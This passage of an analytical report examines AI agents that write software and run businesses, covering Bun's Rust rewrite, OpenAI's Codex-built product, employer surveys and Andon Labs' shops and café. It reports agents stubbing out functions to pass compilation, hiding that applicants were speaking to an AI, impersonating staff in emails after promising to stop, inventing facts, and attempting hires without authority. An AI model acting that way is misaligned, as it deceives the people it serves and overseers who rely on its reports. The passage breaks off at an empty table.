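Stanford Law School also asks who would be liable if an intruder got in through a fault that no human had seen. It could be the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the AI model, or the company that sold the product. An injured customer would probably pursue the seller first, as with any other software. The analysis's stronger point is that nobody could explain why the code was written that way, and engineers who stop reading code may lose the ability to find out.

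Customers would also struggle to judge the product before buying it. An honest seller would have to tell them that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it on imitation services, and that it scored high enough, though no industry standard defines a sufficient score. The contracts for AI-built products contain nearly the same disclaimers that sellers used when engineers read every line of code.

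Stanford Law School suggests that a confident seller could offer a warranty tied to its satisfaction score or to the range of scenarios it tested. Nobody had done so by February 2026, partly because insurers had no category for such software and investors might see the warranty as a needless liability. A large customer could also write its own scenarios and keep them secret from the seller, so that neither the seller's agents nor its staff could prepare for the test.

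### A million lines at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar attempt by a team at OpenAI to build a new product for internal use. The team started with no code in late August 2025. Five months later, the product had about a million lines, all written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex also wrote the tests, documentation and monitoring tools. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

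Three engineers, later seven, oversaw roughly 1,500 pull requests averaging about 670 lines each. Lopopolo, who was on the team, reports 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At that rate, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to review everything. The team made human review optional instead, and agents now do almost all the reviewing. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* describes a stricter rule of no human reviews, but Lopopolo says that people may still review changes if they want to.

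The product has had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. This is better evidence than a demonstration, because people who use a product every day notice when it breaks. But colleagues testing an early version are more forgiving than paying customers, and Lopopolo doesn't say how often the product failed.

The engineers spent much of their time making the work suitable for agents. Codex couldn't use decisions that existed only in a chat or an engineer's memory, so people had to put these in files it could read. They first tried one large instruction manual, but it took up too much of the text that the model could consider at once and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and an agent now looks for documents that no longer match the code.

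Quality also declined over time, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the existing code, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They have since written their preferences down as rules, and agents regularly check the code for violations and submit corrections. Lopopolo says most of these corrections take less than a minute to review. He also says nobody knows whether a program built this way will stay coherent over several years, and warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment.

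### Translating Bun in 11 days

The Bun project has published much more about its results. Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig, and in May 2026 he used agents to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

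Sumner isn't a neutral source. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company hadn't yet released. But he describes his failures in detail, and anyone can download and test the result.

He wanted to switch languages because Zig requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and their mistakes kept making Bun crash or waste memory. Rust's compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes before anyone runs the program.

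Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at a time. Typically, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults in it, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

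None of the code worked at first. After the agents had translated all of it and sorted out the dependencies between its parts, the compiler found about 16,000 errors. The workflows divided these among the agents, then moved on to the tests that still failed.

Sumner mostly watched, and when something went wrong he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code himself. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began interfering with each other's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, much like StrongDM's "return true". He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

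The AI for the rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Compared with three engineer-years of work, that is $55,000 a year per engineer, which is cheap by American standards. But Sumner says Bun would never have spent a year on a rewrite, so the agents did work the company would otherwise have skipped and didn't save it three salaries.

The translated program passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms, and Sumner says nobody deleted or skipped any. He reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster on his benchmarks. In a test that builds the same project 2,000 times, it uses about 0.6 gigabytes of memory, down from 6.7. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his installed copy.

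This is strong evidence that agents can do a very large engineering task, but the task suited them unusually well. An agent translating a program can look at the old version to see what the code should do, whereas an agent building something new may find that nobody has decided yet. The agents could also work on many files at once, because how the parts fit together was already defined in the old program.

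Bun also had an excellent set of tests, with more than a million checks. Its developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. They had accumulated these tests while building and fixing the original program. A team starting a new product has no such collection, and if its agents write the tests, it has the same problem as StrongDM.

Even these tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards) and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original program updated a record as part of an internal check. Rust removes that kind of check from the version users receive, so the update disappeared too. The version for developers still worked, which must have made the fault harder to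 notice.

Sumner compared much of the old and new code himself, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, made sure the tests were running, and decided when to merge the result. This is closer to sampling the agents' work than to full delegation. He had also created the original program, so he was unusually well placed to spot a bad translation.

### More code, few more releases

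The million lines at OpenAI and the million lines that agents added to Bun measure output, but customers care more about outcomes, such as whether the software does something new or breaks less often. Output is much easier to count, and agents can increase it without improving outcomes. For example, a team can double its pull requests by splitting each one in two, and OpenAI's total includes corrections to code that Codex had written badly.

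Studies of larger groups of developers find big increases in output. He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

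At the top of that range, developers were doing 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much coding per release. The extra work may still be useful, since each release might contain more improvements, or developers might be fixing old faults that they never used to have time for. The lack of extra downloads is only weak evidence that users weren't getting much better software, because better software may take a long time to attract new users.

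Review could explain some of the gap. If agents double the number of pull requests and the same people have to read them all, finished code will wait in a queue. Dropping human review might then let releases catch up with coding. But if developers lack good ideas about what to release, dropping review would only give them more code.

### Agents in the laboratories' own research

The companies that build the models also use them heavily. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Like a resolution rate, this share doesn't show who made the decisions. If an engineer spends a morning designing an experiment and Claude then writes all 500 lines of code for it, Claude's share of that code is 100%.

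In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Measuring who leads the work is more useful than measuring who wrote the code. But Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude was leading. Independent raters would make the figure more convincing.

OpenAI makes a narrower claim in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene.

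*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who work outside the AI laboratories. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that hadn't yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the projects with an OpenAI model and got a similar outcome.

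Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the original authors may have favored their own approach. Still, the study separates two abilities that the companies' figures tend to combine. An agent can write an experiment's code and get it to run without producing a result that an expert in the subject would accept. Similarly, agents could easily build product features that all work correctly but that customers don't want.

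### Who decides what to build

At StrongDM, OpenAI and Bun, people set product priorities and decided what to build, and agents had authority only after that.

| Decision | StrongDM | OpenAI's internal product | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Humans | Humans | Sumner |
| How to write the code | Agents | Agents, within a structure that humans chose | Agents, following a guide that Sumner checked |
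| Whether a change is good enough | Agents, using scenarios and a score | Mostly agents | Agents for each change, Sumner for the whole |
| How to change the process when it fails | Humans | Humans | Sumner |

Lopopolo says the engineers at OpenAI prioritise the work, turn users' feedback into criteria the software must meet, and check the results. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on his account published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that a good system should direct human effort where it matters most and needn't try to eliminate it.

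Companies may have kept this decision partly because they can't test it in the same way. An agent can find out within minutes whether a change breaks the program, but it may take months to learn whether the change was worth making. A satisfaction score doesn't help much, because it measures how well the software handles the scenarios somebody chose, so software that nobody needs could score 100%.

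Agents do make some decisions about maintenance. At OpenAI, they look for code that breaks the team's rules and propose repairs without waiting for a person to notice the problem. At Bun, an automated tool feeds unusual inputs to parts of the program and sends any faults it finds to Claude, which submits a fix for humans to review. This had led to around 15 pull requests by July 2026. In both cases, people had already decided what counts as a fault, so the agents choose which repairs to make but don't decide which product to build.

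Agents can also make product decisions that nobody meant to give them, such as how large a project the software supports. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the original program had room for about 8.4 million. During the translation, an agent put in a small number as a temporary placeholder, and neither the reviewing agents nor the tests caught it. That lowered the limit to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some users' projects that exceeded it.

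## Many firms at once: employer surveys and a randomised trial

A company whose agents failed without publicity has little reason to publish the results, so the companies that do publish are probably not typical. Surveys include some of the companies that don't publish, but they rely on what managers report.

### Four surveys of employers

The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) asked heads of customer service whether AI had led them to cut staff. *The AI hiring paradox*, from the staffing firm Robert Half, draws on the firm's survey about jobs that employers cut and later restored. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) covers redundancies and employers' regrets about them. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm McKinsey asked how widely companies use agents and whether AI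 has affected their profits.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | October 2025 | 321 customer service leaders | 20% had reduced support staff because of AI |
| Robert Half | Reported in mid-2026 | About 2,000 US hiring managers | 32% had cut a role because of AI and later refilled it (the wording varies) |
| Orgvue | February to March 2025 | 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries | 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |
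| Tinkoff and colleagues | May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | 40% of those at firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents; 37% of all respondents saw some effect on profit |

All four organisations sell something related to their findings. Robert Half, a recruitment firm, found that employers had to refill jobs, and Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found that employers had planned badly, though both findings could still be right.

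Gartner's 20% amounts to about 64 people. Another 55% said their staffing was stable while they served more customers. Some of these departments might have hired more people without AI, so the 20% could understate its effect on jobs. Gartner (2026) later reported from the same survey that 31% had made or were planning layoffs because of AI. The 31% includes plans up to March 2027 and excludes reductions made by not replacing people who leave, so the difference between the two figures doesn't mean that cuts rose by half.

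McKinsey's survey is the only one of the four that asks directly about agents. It defines them as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", and asks how far the organisation uses them in each business function. A company could accurately report that it was scaling such agents even if a human approved everything they did. The 40% also includes any company scaling agents in at least one function. Among companies of all sizes, the highest share scaling agents in any single function was 12%, in IT.

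The 37% who reported some effect on profit are a share of all respondents, including those at small firms and at firms without agents, so the figure can't show how often agents increase profit. Many respondents may also have been guessing. Of those who use AI in their own jobs, 28% were midlevel managers or more junior staff, who wouldn't normally know how AI had affected the company's earnings. Still, the share reporting an effect was about the same a year earlier, when only 27% of respondents at large firms were scaling agents. It would probably have risen if agents were quickly raising profits at many more companies.

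### What Robert Half's 32% measures

Robert Half has described its result in two ways. *The AI hiring paradox* says that "3 in 10 employers" cut positions after adopting AI and later restored them, which makes the figure a share of all employers. Robert Half's *Navigating the AI era* gives 32% as a share of those "who eliminated positions". Dawn Fay, the firm's operational president, described it the second way to the television station WPXI. Journalists have used both. Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* gives the figure as a share of all employers, and IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* switches between the two within a few sentences.

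The difference is large. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 managers had cut a role because of AI. On the narrow version, 256 of them refilled it, or 13% of the whole sample. On the broad version, 640 did, or four in five of those who had cut a role.

The narrow version seems more likely. The broad one requires at least 32% of managers to have cut a role because of AI, but only 14% of respondents at AI-using organisations in McKinsey's survey said AI had helped shrink their workforce. That comparison is rough, because a company can cut one role without shrinking. But Robert Half also surveyed 1,365 hiring managers in Canada, and Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* clearly gives the result, 34%, as a share of those who had eliminated positions.

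Neither version gives a share of firms, because large firms have more hiring managers. Suppose one firm has 40 hiring managers and nine others have two each. If only the large firm refills a role and all its managers know about it, 40 of the 58 managers will say yes, which is 69% of managers but 10% of firms. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* rightly warns against reading the 32% as a third of companies.

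Some rehiring is also normal. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports an analysis by Visier of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. About 5.3% of laid-off employees eventually returned to their former employer, a rate that had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen slightly. If each person's return is independent, a firm that lays off seven people at that rate has a 32% chance of taking back at least one of them. Visier counted returning people and Robert Half asked about refilled roles, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But even if a third of firms had refilled a role, that alone wouldn't show that AI had done badly.

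### When managers blame AI

Three of the surveys ask managers what caused a job cut, which is often hard to know. Suppose a shop with 100 support workers installs an agent in the same month that it loses a tenth of its customers, and then lays off 15 people. Its managers could honestly disagree about whether AI or weak sales caused the layoffs.

Managers also have reasons to attribute cuts to AI. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, described by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money trouble. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross thinks wider economic conditions influenced most recent cuts (Gartner, 2026).

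Workers' answers are very different. In early 2026, Gallup asked unemployed Americans who had been laid off to describe the main reason in their own words, and only 1% named AI. Others may not have known if AI was the reason, since employers don't always explain layoffs. Gartner's estimates fall in between. It linked 21% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI in some way, and 13% in the second half, according to CFO Brew's *AI layoffs more about 'repositioning' than 'replacement'*.

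Orgvue's figure for regret has further problems. Leaders admitted making "wrong decisions about those redundancies", which could mean that they should have kept everyone, or that they dismissed the wrong people or moved too early. Canadian HR Reporter reports this as leaders saying that the cuts themselves were wrong. The 55% is a share of the 39% of leaders who made redundancies, so it represents about 21% of all the leaders. Without knowing how many leaders regret ordinary redundancies, we can't tell whether 55% is high.

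Orgvue has since reported, in *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026), that 32% of organisations that made redundancies to save money with AI had to rehire. Robert Half's figure is also 32%, but that is a coincidence.

The trends Orgvue reports deserve less trust. Its *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2026) says that 69% of organisations in the 2025 survey expected to be taking full advantage of AI by the end of that year, but the figure Orgvue published at the time was 76%. The same report says that 78% of organisations had AI projects that failed or remained in pilot. More than half of that figure comes from pilots, some of which may yet succeed.

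### Why employers hire again

Companies sometimes rehire because the AI couldn't do the job, but they also rehire for other reasons. In Robert Half's Canadian survey, 38% of the managers who had restored roles said that AI needed more human oversight than they expected, and the same share said that demand had grown and they needed more capacity. Managers could give several reasons. The percentages for the eight reasons reported by Canadian HR Reporter add up to 289%, or almost three reasons per manager on average.

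Two shops might each dismiss five support workers and later hire three for different reasons. One might rehire because its agent invented refund rules and customers left. The other might rehire because, although its agent worked well, sales rose by half and brought in more of the difficult cases that the agent passes to staff. Both managers would give Robert Half the same answer, that they had cut roles because of AI and then restored them. Another 37% of the Canadian managers said that their teams had never fully or consistently adopted the AI tools, so some of those companies may have handed over very little work.

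Press reports make these cases even less clear. Thubron writes that Ford rehired and promoted more than 350 veteran engineers because its AI lacked their knowledge. IBTimes UK points out that Ford hired or promoted them over three years, that some came from suppliers, and that the company hasn't said it dismissed them all because of AI.

Counting rehires can also miss failures. A company whose agents make mistakes has no reason to rehire if it kept all its staff or hasn't noticed the mistakes. To recognise a failed handover, researchers would have to ask companies which decisions the agents made, how often they were wrong, and how the workload changed. The published results of these four surveys cover none of this.

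### Gartner's forecasts for 2027

Gartner has also made two predictions about AI and customer service jobs that people can easily mistake for survey results. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to cut their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. In February 2026, it predicted that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles.

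Gartner's October 2025 data show how many service leaders had reduced staff by then, but not how many later rehired. The later forecast will also be hard to check, because someone would have to decide whether an "AI support specialist" is doing a dismissed support worker's old job, and whether one new employee is enough to count.

Managers' predictions have been poor. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who took both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who responded doesn't explain the gap. This fits Gartner's prediction that companies would abandon planned cuts, although 39% of respondents now expect a reduction in the coming year.

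### A randomised trial of job interviews

Even with an accurate survey, it is hard to tell what caused what. In McKinsey's survey, 6% of respondents credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's profit and say it has brought significant value. They are more than three times as likely as other respondents to be scaling agents in most business functions. The agents may have raised profits, or well-run companies may have had the money and skill to use more agents.

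*Voice AI in Firms*, a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), avoids this problem by randomly assigning about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The applicants were seeking customer service jobs in the Philippines through a recruitment firm. Human recruiters assessed every interview alongside a standardised test and decided who should get an offer.

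For the same number of applicants, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Because the numbers starting work and staying 30 days rose by almost the same proportion, someone hired after an AI interview was about as likely to last a month as someone hired after a human one.

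The interview transcripts suggest this was because the AI drew out more information relevant to hiring than human interviewers did. Applicants didn't seem to mind the AI, and 78% of those given a choice picked it.

Random assignment makes the trial much stronger evidence than the surveys. With so many applicants, the groups should have been nearly identical in ability, experience and eagerness for the job, and a busy season or a rise in wages would have affected all of them. The researchers could therefore compare job offers and job starts directly, without relying on managers' opinions about what AI had caused.

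The gain might still change if a firm used AI for every interview. If two applicants compete for one vacancy, offering it to the one the AI interviewed can mean the other misses out. Some of the 12% could therefore be jobs that shifted from one group to the other, and that part would disappear once everybody had the same kind of interview. This matters less for employers that hire in bulk and have places for every suitable applicant.

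The experiment also tested only one step of recruitment. A recruitment department decides which jobs to advertise and what standard to require, makes offers, and deals with applicants who believe it treated them unfairly. The AI took over none of those decisions, though it had some influence over them because an interviewer's follow-up questions determine what recruiters learn about an applicant.

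To test handing over the hiring decision itself, researchers would have to randomly assign the decision on each applicant to a recruiter or an agent, then follow the new employees for much longer than a month. A company could assign its own live cases in the same way. The results might be worse than in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, because their recruiters adjusted to the AI. They gave higher scores to the interviews it conducted, but relied more on the standardised test when deciding whom to hire.

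## Agents in charge of real shops and cafés

In a few businesses, agents have handled purchasing, pricing, hiring and customer service together, with real money. These businesses are tiny, but they show how one kind of decision affects another. For example, an agent that grants every discount request could earn excellent customer ratings while selling its stock at a loss.

Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. Andon had built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, and wanted to see how agents would cope with real customers. It publishes detailed accounts of its agents' failures, unlike most companies that report resolution rates.

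### The shop in Anthropic's office

Early in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they named Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It also dealt with its customers, Anthropic's employees, over Slack.

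Claudius did parts of the job well. Anthropic reports that the agent quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, refused requests for harmful items, and took up an employee's suggestion to sell unusual products by pre-order.

But the shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, an office craze, without looking up their cost, and so sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

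Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. On an item that costs $8 and sells for $10, the discount turns a $2 profit into a loss of 50 cents. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced a plan to get rid of discount codes but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist. The next day it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this episode. The company concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the failures.

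Other agents had similar trouble. By August 2025, Andon had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the machines had sold over $14,000 of goods, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in. One agent announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. After someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent asked Andon for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

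### Procedures and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could collect payment before ordering a product. Losing weeks became rare, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London.

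Anthropic says that making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, which preserves what an organisation has learned from its mistakes. Procedures seem especially useful for Claudius, which had decided to stop offering discounts and then resumed them within days, because a checklist works even if the agent has forgotten the reason for it.

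We can't tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made many of them over the same few months. Customers had also started to get tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have helped profits even if the agent hadn't improved.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive, to set sales targets and rule on financial requests. It did this partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away, and the change seemed to reduce discounts.

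| What customers received | Change after Cash's arrival |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Free items | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

A refund usually costs a shop more than a discount. Suppose Claudius buys a T-shirt for $12 and prices it at $20. A 25% discount still leaves a $3 profit, but a full refund means a $12 loss unless the customer returns the shirt in a condition to resell. Anthropic doesn't give the total value of each kind of concession, so it's unclear whether the shop gave away more or less than before. Anthropic suspects the business became profitable despite its chief executive.

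Cash refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. A human manager with sensible staff might approve the same share, so this rate isn't damning by itself. The agents' other conversations are more worrying. They sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from business to "eternal transcendence". They were also ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

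Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so Cash, the supervisor, shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Stanford Law School raised a similar objection to StrongDM's use of AI to judge AI-written code.

Building the supervisor on a different model might not be enough. Andon had used six models by August 2025 and found that all its agents tried too hard to please customers. A chief executive agent built on another developer's model might have spotted the problem with the onions and still approved the refunds. Anthropic doesn't report trying one, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

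A third agent, Clothius, was a more successful addition. It designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

Even with these improvements, people could talk Claudius into bad decisions. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum. Another employee claimed, with no evidence, that his part of the organisation had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to give the job back to Cash.

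### The Wall Street Journal's trial

After Anthropic noticed that its employees were making fewer attempts to trick Claudius, it let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the original and the improved set-up in their newsroom. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says the agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but was quickly manipulated. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the reporters persuaded it to give away snacks and even a PlayStation 5.

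The reporters had an incentive to look for weaknesses, because an agent giving away a games console makes a better story than routine sales. The trial therefore shows that people could exploit the agent, but not how much money it would lose to ordinary customers.

That loss depends heavily on what share of customers exploit the agent. Suppose one customer in 1,000 talks an agent into giving away a $500 console. The average loss is 50 cents per customer, which a shop might tolerate. If word gets around and the share rises to one in 50, the average loss is $10. A company that tests a refund agent on last year's customers could miss this risk, because those customers had no such agent to exploit.

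### Andon Market in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit, according to Observer. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the shop Andon Market and stocked books, candles, prints and games. It also set the prices and opening hours, hired contractors and recruited two full-time workers.

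Luna made some sensible decisions, such as turning down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. But The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. It picked a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront. Around the opening weekend, it failed to make sure that anyone was working and had to ask its new employees at the last minute to come in.

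Luna also didn't always tell applicants that they were talking to an AI. It said that disclosing this at the start would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. SFist reports that Felix Johnson, who got a job, asked during the hiring process whether he would ever speak to a human, and Luna told him no.

A failed sale in June shows how much the shop depended on Luna. John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, wanted to buy two mugs. Customers had to order by telephone from Luna, which was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take any form of payment. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. If the employee had been allowed to accept $40 in cash, the shop could have made the sale on the spot.

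### The August dismissal

In August 2026, Andon announced that Luna had fired someone, possibly the first time an AI boss had done so. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee had also gone to buy snacks with the company card after Luna withdrew permission.

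Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the policy was no longer in its memory. It only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon's staff eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A human had to deliver the news because Luna had advised giving it in a conversation (Pirate Wires, 2026).

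"AI fires human" therefore overstates Luna's role. Luna performed only one of Fama and Jensen's four steps, proposing the firing, and it needed a prompt to do that. For this decision, the arrangement was close to drafting, even though Luna could order stock and set prices on its own. A company should describe its delegation one decision at a time, because the same agent can have full authority over stock and very little over staffing.

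The case may also ease the fear that AI managers will be ruthless. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Another employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". But Luna was lenient at least partly because it lost track of its own rules, so an agent with a better memory might be much stricter. Luna also hastily recommended a replacement who had missed the first scheduled interview.

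A failure to act is harder for a supervisor to catch than a bad decision. A log would show Luna's order for 1,000 toilet seat covers as soon as it was placed, but it would have no entry for the day Luna should have acted on the lateness and didn't.

The shop had not made a profit by August. The most recent detailed figures come from May, when Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. That is a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month, which would use up the $100,000 in 12 to 16 months even if setup had cost nothing.

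The real loss may be larger. Luna's estimate leaves $6,800 after rent for wages, stock and everything else. Two full-time workers at about $21 an hour would use up all of that, so the estimate may leave something out. Luna has also invented facts about the shop. Moneywise reports that it once told NBC why it stocked a particular brand of tea, then admitted by email that the shop doesn't sell tea.

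### The café in Stockholm

Andon opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini model. The Associated Press article *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for serving food and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers, and advertised for staff. Mona hired two baristas, who make the coffee and serve customers.

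Mona was much worse at keeping the café stocked. It ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Andon, quoted by Willison in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

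In Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Hanna Petersson of Andon blames Mona's limited memory. Once an old order no longer fits in the text that the model can process at once, Mona can no longer take it into account. This looks like the same weakness that brought back Claudius's discounts and hid Luna's attendance policy. It has now appeared in three businesses, on models from two developers, so it probably isn't specific to one set-up. It matters more when an agent runs a whole function than when it does a single task, since an agent can answer one customer well without remembering what it promised last month.

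Other problems came from rules that a human manager could easily have followed. Swedish businesses rely heavily on BankID, a digital identity system that Mona couldn't use. Mona therefore favoured suppliers that didn't ask for BankID, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. The contract may be good value, but Mona had no basis for judging that.

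The most serious incident involved an application for an alcohol licence. Mona emailed officials in the name of an Andon employee, reasoning that they would take a human more seriously. When told off, it promised to stop, but soon afterwards it sent another message in a different employee's name. An agent's promise clearly isn't enough to prevent this, so a company that wants to do so has to make its email system block the agent from using somebody else's name.

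In May, PYMNTS covered the café under the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The café had taken in more than $5,700 in its first few weeks, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, mostly because of one-off costs.

By November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Spring sales averaged roughly $200 a day, and fewer than ten purchases could match that only if they averaged more than $20 each. Sales have therefore probably fallen a long way, and anyone who judged the café in May would have thought it was doing much better.

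The model's costs look high mainly because the café has so few customers. If nine customers spend $8 each, the café takes in $72 in a day, which wouldn't pay a human manager either. A busy department could spread the cost over far more work.

### The work people kept

People did much more at these businesses than manual work such as carrying boxes and pouring coffee, although Petersson describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026).

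| Kind of work | Office machines | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
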